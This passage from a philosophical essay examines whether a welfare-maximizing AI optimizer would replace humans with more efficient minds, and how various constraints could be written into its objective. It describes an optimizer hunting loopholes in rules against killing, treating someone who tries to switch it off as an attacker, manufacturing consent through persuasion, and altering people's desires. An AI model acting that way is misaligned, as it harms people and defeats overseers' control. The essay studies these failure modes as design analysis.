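Nebel's own version doesn't depend on who is choosing. It covers things that are worth caring about for their own sake, and gives us reason to preserve them when and because this is good for them. Living longer can make a person's life as a whole better. But on Nebel's version, as on narrow person-affecting views, coming into existence can't benefit anyone, so caring about the rich minds for their own sake gives us no reason to create them. Nebel suggests it might also cover artworks, friendships and ecosystems.

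All three versions give finite bonuses. Nebel says the reasons he discusses can be outweighed, and a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute. The bonus is most likely to prevent replacement when the replacement is only a little better, as with the statue. In Suboptimal Earth, where killing everyone adds only slightly to total welfare, even a small bias could forbid it. If genetically altered humans would get 44 units from resources that give an existing person 40, any bonus above 4 units keeps the person alive, but against A the bonus would have to exceed 39,960 units.

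The same bias would protect digital minds. It would give software companies a reason to keep an existing mind when a slightly better edition came out, rather than erase each mind as it became obsolete.

### Are people only receptacles?

Cohen's complaint about the statue resembles a common objection to utilitarianism. That objection builds on Singer's picture of sentient beings as receptacles. If only the contents matter, the objection goes, utilitarians must see people as replaceable containers for welfare. Chappell replies in *Value Receptacles* that this is true only of crude versions of the theory.

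One complaint is that utilitarians treat death as only a loss of future happiness. Chappell answers that they can also say death is bad because it thwarts someone's plans and projects. This harm might outweigh the gain from a slightly happier replacement.

Another complaint is that utilitarians care about people only as containers for pleasure. Chappell agrees that this attitude would be perverse, but says that utilitarians can value pleasure because it is good for the person who feels it. They would then relieve someone's pain for that person's sake, and not just to reduce the amount of pain in the world.

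The deepest version of the objection is about treating people as replaceable. Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever victim she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake, because she sees each victim's welfare only as a means to a larger total.

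He therefore proposes *token-pluralistic utilitarianism*, on which each person's welfare is a separate good that matters in itself. A utilitarian of this kind would feel torn between the two victims. She would still accept a harm to one person for a greater benefit to another, but she would see that the benefit outweighs the harm without canceling it. You have nothing to regret if you invest $5 and earn $10, but if you harm one person to help another, there is still something to regret for the first person's sake.

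This seems a good answer to the charge of disrespect, but it doesn't change what a utilitarian should do. An optimizer with a token-pluralistic objective would kill the person for A just as readily as one that cared only about the total, though it might have reason to regret it. Chappell doesn't claim otherwise, and says that critics may still reject utilitarianism because of the acts it recommends. Only the extra badness of thwarted projects could change the ranking, but that badness is finite, and in our example it would have to exceed 39,960 units to do so.

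In a footnote, he leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones. His own theory suggests a possible reason for that preference. Before a new mind exists, there is no particular individual for whose sake we could create it, so he thinks our concern for merely possible people must be impersonal in a way that our concern for an actual person like Bob isn't.

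*The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an online article on the same debate, adds that utilitarians accept that people are distinct but deny that this lets each person veto any trade-off that goes against them. The article quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer's remark that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help others already accepts some trade-offs of this kind. But taxes leave the taxpayer alive and help people who would otherwise go without. In A, nobody would go without anything if the optimizer left the person alone.

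### Is the new life a consequence of the killing?

In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel tries to block replacement without changing how utilitarians count welfare. He argues that a good outcome can make up for a killing only if it is a consequence of that killing. In November 2017, somebody shot a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. Suppose another lynx was born at the park just afterward and had an equally good life. That birth wouldn't make the shooting permissible, because the second lynx would have been born anyway.

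In the usual replacement case, the new animal wouldn't have existed if the first hadn't been killed. But Miguel points out that killing one animal doesn't by itself create another, because the farmer also has to breed animals and care for the young. He proposes that the consequences of a *sequence* of actions are not consequences of the individual actions in it. The new animal's life results from the whole sequence, so it can't justify the killing. On this view, an agent that judges each act separately couldn't use the 40,000 units in A to justify killing the person in our example, because the killing itself would only lose 40 units.

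Miguel argues that the restriction is useful in other cases too. Suppose you save someone's life, and another person has decided to commit a murder if you succeed. Without the restriction, the murder could make your rescue wrong. The restriction also helps with the worry that nobody can know whether an act is right because its effects go on forever. If you spare a pregnant woman whose descendant becomes a dictator, the dictator's crimes don't count against you, because they also result from the dictator's choices.

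These examples are persuasive because somebody else makes the later choice. In replacement, the optimizer can carry out every step itself, and it knows what it will do next. A restriction that ignored this would also rule out surgery, because a surgeon's first cut harms the patient and the benefit depends on what the surgeon does afterward. If that benefit doesn't count as a consequence of the first cut, the cut is wrong. Miguel could reply that an operation is a single action, but then it is hard to see why replacing someone couldn't be one too.

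Miguel considers a case in which pressing one button kills an animal and starts the process that raises another. He replies that somebody first had to set up the machine, so the new life still results from a sequence. This reply seems to prove too much, since almost every useful act depends on what people did earlier. A doctor who gives a patient a drug relies on the people who made it, but the patient's recovery is surely a consequence of giving the drug. In one of Miguel's own examples, you push a person on the street, and a bullet happens to miss them as a result. He counts their survival as a consequence of the push alone, even though somebody presumably fired the bullet first.

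Other cases need no machine. A kangaroo can carry a dormant embryo that starts to develop again when she loses the joey in her pouch. Painlessly killing the joey would cause another to develop, without anyone setting up the process or doing anything more. The restriction doesn't seem to rule out replacement here. An optimizer might do something similar by releasing a process that turns a person's body directly into hardware for new minds.

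Miguel claims only that standard act-utilitarianism, which judges individual acts, doesn't imply that animals are replaceable. He accepts that a theory that also judges sequences of actions might imply that they are. An optimizer that chooses between plans has to compare sequences of actions, so his argument would protect people only if the optimizer didn't plan ahead.

### Writing a constraint into an objective

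Designers who want a constraint against killing still have to decide how an optimizer should follow it. They could subtract a large penalty for each killing the optimizer commits. They could tell it to minimize killings by anyone and consider welfare only after that. Or they could forbid it to kill and let it maximize welfare in any other way. The table shows whether the optimizer would carry out each act if the only alternative were to do nothing. The penalty is a million units, and everyone involved has 40 good years left.

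| | Penalty for its own killings | Fewest killings by anyone | No killings of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the person to create A | No | No | No |
| Kill the person to create minds worth 2 million units | Yes | No | No |
| Kill one person to stop someone else from killing two | No | Yes | No |
| Build another machine that will kill the person to create A | Yes | No | Yes |

A finite penalty for killing works the same way as a bonus for existing people. A penalty above 39,960 units blocks A, but an efficient enough group of new minds will outweigh it. No group could outweigh an infinite penalty, but nearly every act has some tiny chance of killing someone. Every such act would then have an infinitely bad expected result, and the optimizer couldn't rank safe acts above dangerous ones. If it compared the probabilities of killing instead, it would use all its resources to make that probability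 slightly smaller.

An optimizer that minimizes all killings doesn't respect a constraint in the usual sense, because it treats killing as something to reduce by whatever means works best. Suppose people kill 400,000 others each year. At that rate, it would take 20,000 years for them to kill 8 billion. If humanity would otherwise last longer than that, killing everyone now would lead to fewer killings than leaving people alone. (Preventing all further births would lead to fewer still.)

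A constraint is usually understood as a limit on what each agent may do. An optimizer's objective can include such a limit if it ranks every act of killing by the optimizer below every other act, and ranks the rest by welfare. The limit has to apply to each act at the time the optimizer chooses it. Suppose the optimizer instead aimed to kill as few people as possible over its lifetime, and expected that someone's tampering would make it kill two people next year. It would kill that person today to prevent this.

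The optimizer would look for ways around even a limit on each act, and the last row of the table shows one such way. Designers could extend the rule to acts that lead others to kill, but they would then have to choose how likely a death must be before the rule applies. If the rule allowed any act with less than a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a killing, the optimizer could perform 10,000 acts with a 1-in-10,000 chance each. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one killing would be about 63%.

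Every rule against killing also has to define what it forbids. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* points out that some acts will fall just outside an absolute ban because the path from the act to the death is slightly less direct, or because the victim barely fails to count as innocent. Such cases are rare for a human trying to behave well, but an optimizer would search for them, because the permitted act that produces the most welfare might be one that only just fails to count as killing. McMahan's exception for people who have made themselves liable to be killed would be especially risky. The optimizer might classify someone who tried to switch it off as an attacker, because switching it off would prevent a vast amount of welfare.

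D'Alessandro argues more generally that AIs governed by standard versions of *deontology*, the kind of moral theory that includes constraints, need not be especially safe. One version he considers, moderate deontology, lets constraints give way when enough is at stake. Where morality and safety conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, he would choose safety, because extinction is irreversible and nobody will be nearly certain that they gave an AI the right principles and that it applies them correctly.

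This gives designers a reason to make the limit absolute, even if McMahan is right that no moral constraint is absolute. A machine with an absolute limit would sometimes refuse to kill one person to save thousands, which could be a terrible mistake. But a machine with a threshold would have to judge when enough was at stake, and if it overestimated the welfare of new minds, it could kill everyone. An absolute limit seems better for such a powerful agent, though it would still let the optimizer replace people in ways that didn't count as killing them.

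## Replacement without killing

An optimizer that is forbidden to kill can still replace people by waiting for them to die and ensuring that few or no new people are born. Philosophers have been more willing to defend this than any other form of replacement. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should engineer our own extinction once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than we do and make better use of resources.

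### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. He also assumes that we could leave out the defects evolution gave us, such as aging, wanting things we can't have, acting against our own interests and treating each other cruelly.

His moral premise, the *Future Beneficence Principle*, is that we should make the lives of future generations much better whenever the sacrifice for us is fairly small, even if this changes who those future beings are. He supports it with a more familiar principle about harm, the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, which is that we should not improve our own well-being when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if doing so changes who will exist. Most people accept something like the second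 principle. Without it, we could justify heating the planet for profit on the grounds that the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed.

Anyone who accepts the principle about harm but rejects the one about benefits needs to identify an important difference between them. It could be the difference between doing and allowing. Shiller finds this distinction suspect, and thinks it seems plausible mainly because people who do harm often intend it. Neither of his principles mentions intentions. It could also be the difference between lowering well-being and failing to raise it. But when our choice determines who will exist, we can't raise or lower any particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between groups with different levels of well-being, so a duty not to choose the lower level is also a duty to choose the higher one.

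A critic could treat the current course of history as a baseline and say that we must not make the future worse than that but need not make it better. Shiller answers that this makes sense only if history has a course that doesn't depend on our choice. His answer is more convincing when the choice belongs to an optimizer, which controls every birth, than when it belongs to ordinary people, who can reasonably regard having children as what happens unless somebody interferes.

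He also argues that if only harms to the future counted, nearly every large policy would be wrong, because nearly all of them make something in the future worse. This shows that benefits must count too, though perhaps less than harms. That may be enough for his argument, since the successors would gain so much.

The rest of the argument is that effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, and at some point they would produce far more well-being in artificial creatures than in humans. Shiller compares the choice to one parents already face. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Shiller thinks that if our children could have better lives by being made of silicon, the material is no reason to refuse. He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animal life on Earth,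 which would end the suffering of wild animals.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could end because one generation has only artificial children, or because each generation is much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 8 billion people would shrink to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Shiller doesn't claim that we have a strict duty to replace ourselves, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children. He concludes only that doing so is the "good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

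These limits come from the requirement of low cost and from respect for people's choices, so an optimizer that cared only about total welfare would ignore them. The one-child plan creates about 8 billion more humans over the thousand years. With 80 good years each, they would have 640 billion units of welfare. At an exchange ratio of 1,000, the same resources would give new minds 640 trillion units. An optimizer that held the total view but was forbidden to kill would therefore stop all births at once, by sterilizing people if necessary. A right to have children, and to have the means to raise them, would prevent this for as long as people wanted children.

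Shiller says one could resist his conclusion by holding that we owe little to future generations, but he calls that view extreme. The prior-existence view does not support his conclusion, but the pairing views still favor better-off descendants.

### What successors might lack

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes human lives better. If we were all brilliant, rational and free of disease, our lives might lose some of their depth. Difficult achievements require a real chance of failure, and overcoming limits we set ourselves may be worth less than overcoming limits imposed by the world.

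Shiller accepts much of this but replies that it counts against replacement only if human lives already have nearly the best mix of troubles, or if designers couldn't give artificial creatures suitable troubles of their own. Nobody feels lucky to be rash or prone to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that financial stability will mean more to them later. Designers could make creatures that die, gamble, or look for romantic love and mostly fail to find it because of their own insecurities, and they could include only the troubles that improved a life.

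The weak point in this reply is that an obstacle may be worth less if somebody arranged it for your benefit. But the creature would not have arranged its own obstacles, and a designer could leave some of them to chance. Artificial lives might be a little less valuable than Shiller hopes, but that would be far from enough to make them worse than ours.

A second objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch. Nobody designed the human body to be easy to repair, our worst traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, and psychology is far from curing them. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. An enthusiast for enhancement might accept the extra work and resources needed to keep humanity, but an optimizer would do so only if its objective valued humanity separately.

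Others value humans for the variety they add to the world, as we value gorillas and blue whales. Shiller replies that artificial communities could be far more varied for the same resources. If natural variety is what matters, replacement could help preserve it, since humans have been destroying it and a large artificial population could leave much of the Earth to nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. If some humans should remain anyway, he suggests a few small communities would be enough.

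### Defenders of stepping down

Tännsjö, the Swedish utilitarian who asked why people should not step down in favor of happier beings, argues in *Who Cares?* (2021) that it is of the utmost importance for happy sentient life to continue. He would accept a global despotism if nothing else could stop global heating in time. But he thinks species have no value in themselves. He imagines being the last human, about to give way to a posthuman species whose members are more intelligent and happier, and need fewer resources because they are smaller. In that case, he thinks it is all right for the human species to end with him.

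Both judgments follow from the total view. If extinction is terrible because of the happiness lost, a happier replacement removes the reason for regret. Tännsjö's example is easier to accept than a real decision to step down, because the last human has no prospect of children to give up. According to a commenter on the online post *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, he has also written in Swedish that we should embrace a universe of "blissful robots".

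Some people who work on AI hold similar views, often called *successionism*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organizer, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now, and suggested we should hand the flame to AI if AI can spread it further. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter he would be fine with human extinction. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because companies have trained AI on human writing.

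According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the writer David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". One of them is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts Price's essay, in which Sutton compares AIs to children and says that no parent would want to be able to switch off a misbehaving child. He also says that there is nothing sacred about human DNA.

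AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an attack on successionism, distinguishes utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, from accelerationists, who want as much intelligence, complexity and energy use as possible. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction for moral reasons, because they expect AI to be better than us, and about 5% would accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. These figures are not survey results, and they don't cover the general public's views on peaceful replacement.

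The AI successors that an accelerationist would create might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose AI successors only as a fallback, in case something like climate change or an incurable virus brings humanity close to extinction. They seem to allow that these successors might lack conscious experience, and Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that such a world might have little value. He asks how many of us would extend our lives if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of everything, even if we gained encyclopedic knowledge or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also doubts that the plan works as insurance against extinction by AI, because if a network of friendly AIs could stop a hostile one from interfering with our successors, the network could presumably stop it from wiping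 us out.

The prospect of successors without consciousness, which Erler compares to sleepwalkers, is a good reason to reject the accelerationists' goal. But he accepts that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and Shiller assumes they could be.

### Is extinction itself a loss?

Peaceful replacement separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which we usually imagine together. *Equivalence* views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process, so if nobody suffers or dies early, nothing bad has happened. *Further-loss* views hold that the absence of humanity is an additional loss, perhaps of future happiness, of art and science, or of projects that nobody will finish. *Pro-extinctionists* think that being extinct would be better than continuing, usually because of how much people suffer or how much damage they do. Most still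 reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children.

An equivalence theorist has no objection to Shiller's proposal if people freely choose it and the last generations live well. The second condition may be hard to meet. Samuel Scheffler has argued that people who knew humanity was about to end would become detached from much of what gives their lives value. Shiller replies that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, because they would have their artificial descendants for company. This might be enough for people who saw the descendants as continuing their work, but surely not for those who saw them as usurpers.

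Whether replacement is bad on a further-loss view depends on what the view counts as the loss. Successors could supply happiness, art and science, so most further-loss views would count a good replacement as no loss, or even as a gain. Pro-extinctionists who want to end suffering would not object to the end of humanity, but they would object to successors that could also suffer. Of these views, only those on which something specifically human would be lost give a reason to keep humanity going.

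A rule against human extinction may not give an optimizer a reason to keep the human population from dwindling, because philosophers often use "human" broadly. Greaves and MacAskill apply the word to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. Finneron-Burns finds another broad use in the philosopher Toby Ord's work, where humanity would continue even if every person were a different one. An optimizer could preserve humanity in the first sense with machines, and in the second by replacing everyone alive with other people. To prevent dwindling, the rule would have to refer to biological humans and set a minimum number of them, since a token colony would otherwise satisfy it.

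### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery wants humans to continue because she prefers her own kind. She doesn't claim that human bodies have objective value. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to being told to welcome the same thing on a larger scale. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* argues that anyone who says what makes things valuable has to accept that replacing humans might turn out to be best. Panickssery's position avoids this difficulty.

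Panickssery has no objection to gradual change if each generation endorses the next and gives rise to it. He accepts the evolution of chimpanzee-like ancestors into humans on these grounds. He would object to llamas taking over the planet after chimpanzees had raised them for meat, even if the llamas had become clever and virtuous and had sterilized the chimpanzees peacefully.

Shiller regards such attachments as a source of bias, like favoring one's own sex or race, and asks us to set them aside. One of Panickssery's readers similarly replied that biology also gave them a preference for hurting people who oppose them, which they work hard to suppress. They are right that a preference isn't justified just because we inherited it. But loyalty to one's family rarely requires hurting anyone, and few people think parents should suppress it.

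The post *Should The Future Be Human?* defends this partiality with a story about advanced aliens who plan to kill us and take Earth's resources. Almost everyone would side with the humans, even if the aliens were conscious and had hopes and dreams like ours. It would also be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. But both are cases of self-defense, so they support resisting superior beings who attack us, and Shiller's proposal involves no attack.

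Panickssery adds that it would be odd to expect other people to prefer her family to their own. Her preference is therefore a reason for humans not to build an optimizer that would replace them, but not a reason for the optimizer to spare them. AI Frontiers recommends a theory called Eigenism, on which individuals give more weight to the well-being of those more closely connected to them. A human who followed it would favor humans, but an AI might be more closely connected to other AIs. Designers would have to set the AI's weights from a human point of view, which would give existing people another finite bonus.

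### Losing resources

An optimizer in more of a hurry could let people lose what they live on. Consider the equal basic income for humans and digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Let one unit be what a human needs to live for a month. On their energy figures, a digital mind needs only 1/120 of a unit. Suppose that a state has 1,000 human citizens and pays out 100,000 units a month in equal shares, so that each person at first receives a hundred times what they need. With *D* digital minds, everyone receives

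100,000 ÷ (1,000 + *D*).

Humans can no longer live on this once *D* exceeds 99,000. If there are 1,000 digital minds at first and their number doubles every month, this takes less than seven months. The digital minds can keep multiplying until there are about 12 million of them, when the payment becomes too small for them too. The policy treats everyone equally throughout, and nobody attacks anyone.

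Wages could have the same effect. If digital workers can do a person's job, competition may push the wage down toward the cost of running them, which is far below the cost of feeding a human. Competition would probably keep most digital minds poor too. People with savings or shares could live on them as long as the law protected their property, but the law might change if digital minds could vote. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected about a third of citizens to favor civil rights for digital minds within a decade of their creation.

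In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks it would be good for AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, once people have tested them thoroughly and have strong evidence that they are not scheming. One way to do this is to give digital minds political rights, since their numbers would then give them control over most of these decisions. The proposal includes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs make the decisions for the rest of the universe.

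How safe people would be depends on how the AIs decide. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants them to act like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as it would have supporters after ideal reflection. In one illustration, the total view gets 50% of the seats, a person-affecting view 30% and critical-level theories 20%. If this parliament voted on our example, with a narrow person-affecting view and a critical level of 10, replacing the person with the ten rich minds would win by 70% to 30%. A parliament that bargained would probably protect people better, because supporters of the total view could give up one planet and lose little. But humans would then depend on the AIs to keep the bargain.

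A ban on killing usually permits letting people die, so it doesn't prevent this. A ban on taking people's property wouldn't help in the basic income case either, because the state never takes anything. To prevent this kind of replacement, an objective must guarantee people enough food, land and energy to live well. The guarantee must be set in those terms rather than as a share of money, and neither markets nor votes can be allowed to reduce it.

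### Consent that an optimizer produces

Shiller says that nobody should replace humanity against the wishes of people now alive. Designers could therefore require an optimizer to get consent, but this would give it a reason to seek that consent. Suppose it uses honest philosophical arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong, and the last human dies about 120 years later. Someone with an equivalence view might find nothing wrong with this, although the optimizer would have chosen the arguments because they would lead to this outcome.

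The optimizer's arguments don't have to be good to persuade almost everyone. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of persuading each person who still disagrees, and nobody changes their mind back. After 500 messages, about 0.7% of the population (0.99^500) still disagrees.

Pleasant AI companions might keep people from having children as effectively as arguments would. *A gentle apocalypse* describes a future in which people enjoy their AI companions so much that they find other humans, who have needs of their own, tiresome. They have a nagging sense that they should have real babies, but it feels no more urgent than a resolution to eat better. To reassure themselves, they ask their AI to write convincing posts about why a robot takeover wouldn't be so bad.

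People who work on making AI more capable may be easier than others to convince that replacement would be good. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that most of them know the basic arguments that AI could be dangerous, and that almost everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. Successionism lets them do so even if the danger is real. It could still be true, but their agreement is weak evidence for it.

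Designers might instead rely on what people would agree to after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog argues that we have reason to do now what we would want if we reflected more and knew more. For example, you have a reason not to drink something if you would refuse it knowing it was poisoned. But in that case you already want to stay alive and are only missing a fact. Reflection about replacement might change what people want, and it would be up to the optimizer to work out how. If it concluded that wiser humans would accept replacement, it could replace the actual ones without asking them.

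A consent requirement is safer if the optimizer can't gain anything by influencing the answer. For example, the objective could count consent only if people would have given it without the optimizer's efforts to obtain it. The drawback is that people who changed their minds after hearing a sound argument from the optimizer wouldn't count as consenting. The objective should also let people withdraw their consent while enough of them remain to rebuild a population, which rules out sterilizing everyone. These conditions would still let people choose, entirely on their own, to have no children, and it is hard to see who could complain if they did.

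### Changing what people want

An optimizer could also keep everyone alive but change them until they are easy to satisfy. Suppose someone's desires about the next 40 years are worth 40 units in total, and 30 units' worth will be satisfied if the optimizer leaves the person alone. If it alters the person, only 5 units' worth of those desires will be satisfied, but the person will gain a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. That desire is already satisfied, and it is strong enough to be worth 60 units.

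| Desires that count | Leave the person alone | Alter the person |
|---|---|---|
| Only those from before the alteration | 30 | 5 |
| Only those the person has afterward | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 30 | 65 |

If later desires count, the optimizer should alter everybody, and everybody will be glad it did. Replacing their old desires would also free most of the resources those desires required. Counting only earlier desires prevents this, but it would hold people to whatever they wanted on the day the optimizer started. Nobody should have to live by the plans they made at six, and people often approve of changes in themselves that would have horrified them fifteen years earlier.

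A natural compromise is to allow a change if the person endorses it beforehand. Panickssery considers whether she would edit herself, one gene at a time, into her own distant descendant. She is unsure, but thinks she might if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. But small changes add up. Suppose someone accepts any change that preserves 98% of what they care about at the time. After 200 such changes, less than 2% of what they originally cared about is left (0.98^200). Even though they agreed to every step, they might have been appalled at the start if they had seen the result.

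On the account that Erler takes from Parfit, a person's survival requires a sufficiently robust chain of connections between their beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states at different times. The 200 small steps preserve such a chain, while a single step to the same result would probably break it. A ban on killing based on this account would therefore allow the gradual change and forbid the sudden one. McMahan's account treats the two changes more alike, because in both cases the original mind is only very weakly connected to the final one.

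Erler notes that if beliefs and memories don't require experience, people could survive as systems that feel nothing. An optimizer could then switch off everyone's experience without killing anyone. He isn't fully persuaded by the assumptions behind this. He also describes a "benign" form of extinction, in which humanity disappears but its members live on as conscious posthumans. If they chose the change and kept what they cared about, it might be no loss to any of them.

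An objective could close this route by forbidding the optimizer to change what people want unless they ask for the change and would have asked without its influence. It should also compare the person after each change with who they were before the optimizer first altered them, because small changes can add up if each comparison goes back only a day. People could still change by themselves, since the limit would apply only to changes the optimizer makes.

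These rules protect people who already have desires, but a newborn has hardly any. An optimizer that brought up children, or supplied their teachers and friends, could raise a generation with few desires, all of them satisfied, without changing any desire that someone already had. Preventing this requires a further rule that leaves raising children to people the optimizer has not altered.

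## Diminishing returns and guaranteed shares

Rules against killing, starving or altering people limit how an optimizer may pursue its objective. Another approach is to change the objective so that giving everything to the most efficient minds no longer ranks highest, for example by making each further unit of welfare count for less. Prioritarianism applies this discount to each individual's welfare but still favors replacement, so Hong applies it to the welfare of groups instead.

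### Group prioritarianism

On Hong's view, we add up the welfare within each group, apply a concave function *g* to each sum, and add the results. (A concave function, such as a square root, rises more and more slowly.) If humans and super-beneficiaries are the two groups, the value of an outcome is

*g*(total human welfare) + *g*(total super-beneficiary welfare).

In one of his examples, a nature preserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each. A mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans one extra unit each but wipe out the bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet it seems worse. Group prioritarianism can explain why. If humans already have a million units and *g* is the square root function, the mall raises the human score from 1,000 to about 1,000.5, while the preserve raises the bears' score from 0 to about 22.4.

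Now let new minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from resources as humans do, and let *x* be the human share of all resources. With a square root, the value of an outcome is proportional to

√*x* + √(1,000 × (1 − *x*)).

The best split is the one where moving a little more to either group no longer helps, which means

1/√*x* = √1,000 ÷ √(1 − *x*), so 1 − *x* = 1,000*x* and *x* = 1/1,001.

Humans get about 0.1%. With a natural logarithm, the value is ln *x* + ln(1 − *x*) + ln 1,000. The new minds' efficiency adds only the constant ln 1,000, which doesn't affect the best split, so each group gets half. Hong gives both results. The table adds a more sharply curved function, −1/*w*, and a higher exchange ratio.

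| Function applied to each group's welfare *w* | Human share at a ratio of 1,000 | Human share at a ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √*w* | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| ln *w* | 50% | 50% |
| −1/*w* | 97% | 99.9% |

Humanity could end up with almost nothing or almost everything, depending on a choice of curve that the theory leaves open.

A small share may also be too small to support everyone now alive. If an optimizer had only Earth's resources to divide, 0.1% of what now supports 8 billion people would support about 8 million. In Hong's example, the total resources could support 100 humans, and taking square roots still favors replacing all of them. Keeping one human scores √1 + √99,000, or about 315.6, while replacing all 100 scores √100,000, or about 316.2.

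### Which groups count

The result also depends on how we divide beings into groups. If everyone belongs to one group, summing within it gives the total view. If each being is its own group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which also favors replacement.

Hong suggests that a difference between groups matters if it helps explain large gaps in welfare, as the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries would. He doesn't treat this as a requirement, since a minority can deserve some priority even if it is as well off as the majority. Humans surrounded by AIs with human levels of welfare could therefore still count as a separate group.

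A critic might propose silly groups, such as everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob. Hong replies that we should identify the relevant groups partly by asking which redistributions seem better, and giving Bob priority for being in a minority of one clearly doesn't. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on a notion of similarity between possible worlds that we can't pin down without using our judgments about counterfactuals. This is a fair reply for a philosopher who can judge redistributions case by case, but the designers of an optimizer would have to specify the groups in advance or trust it to make those judgments itself.

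If outcomes with different groups were comparable, creating groups could improve the world. A single group with 1,000 units scores √1,000, or about 31.6. If its members began to oppress bald people very slightly, there would be two groups with almost 500 units each, which together would score about 44.7. Hong finds this ridiculous and concludes that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable. He accepts the awkward consequence that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

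His theory still opposes human extinction despite this incomparability. Humans already exist, so every future we can still bring about contains the human group, even if its members all die early. We can therefore compare a future in which humans and super-beneficiaries live together with one in which super-beneficiaries have replaced humans. The shared future is better, given a suitable curve and enough resources. A future with humans alone is incomparable with both. The theory thus licenses either never creating super-beneficiaries or creating them and sharing with them, but not replacing humanity with them.

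An optimizer could still shrink the human share by creating many kinds of minds. Hong considers a case in which each new set of super-beneficiaries forms a new group, and replies that we can't really bring this about, because we would have to treat each group in a completely different way. An optimizer that designs minds from scratch might well be able to. With 1,000 equally efficient kinds, the best human share falls to about one part in a million with a square root, and from a half to 1/1,001 with a logarithm. Outcomes with different numbers of kinds are incomparable, so the objective licenses any number of them.

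### History and the masses

Derek Parfit objected that the average view would require us to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have children. If the ancient Egyptians were happy enough, new people would lower the average across all of history. Hong admits that his theory has a similar implication. To decide whether an Egyptian or a non-Egyptian should get a chocolate bar, we might have to know how well off each group has been since antiquity. He sees this as an advantage because it explains why a group could still be owed reparations after its members have caught up.

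He adds that his theory, unlike the average view, never implies that prolonging a group's existence makes things worse. That is true if prolonging it takes no resources, but an optimizer has to weigh what else those resources could do. Let *P* be all the welfare humans have had so far, and *R* the further welfare humans could get from all remaining resources. With a square root and a ratio of 1,000, the optimizer gives humans nothing more unless *R* is greater than 1,000 × *P*. The welfare of past generations would use up the claims of living people. Designers could prevent this by counting only welfare from the day the optimizer starts, but they would lose Hong's argument for reparations.

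The objection that worries Hong most involves a few extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource can either double the welfare of everyone in that population or create one more royal with a merely okay life. If *g* is concave enough, Hong's theory favors the new royal. He suggests that measuring each group's welfare differently might avoid this result, or that we should accept it for the sake of human survival. Neither of the functions he uses has this result in any normal case. With a logarithm, doubling a group's welfare always adds ln 2, and a new royal adds less than that unless their welfare exceeds that of all the other royals combined. With a square root, doubling adds even more for the larger population. The objection does apply to more concave functions like −1/*w*, which also give humans the most.

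### Humanity without the existing humans

Hong adds up welfare within each group, which is the most serious problem for anyone hoping to protect existing people. Replacing everyone with the genetically altered humans from our earlier example would raise total human welfare by 10%, and so raise the score whatever the shape of the curve. An optimizer with this objective would therefore replace every existing person, even though it would preserve humanity as a group.

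Hong notes that one could use a prioritarian sum within groups instead. This would encourage the optimizer to create many small human lives, for the same reason that ordinary prioritarianism favored the tiny minds.

Designers could make people now alive a group of their own. If returns to each group are logarithmic and there are three groups, existing people would get a third of all resources. But the optimizer could still move resources within that group, from someone who needs expensive medical care to someone who is easy to please. Protecting each person would require applying the theory to individuals again, and groups were introduced because that hadn't worked.

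### Giving up one part in ten thousand

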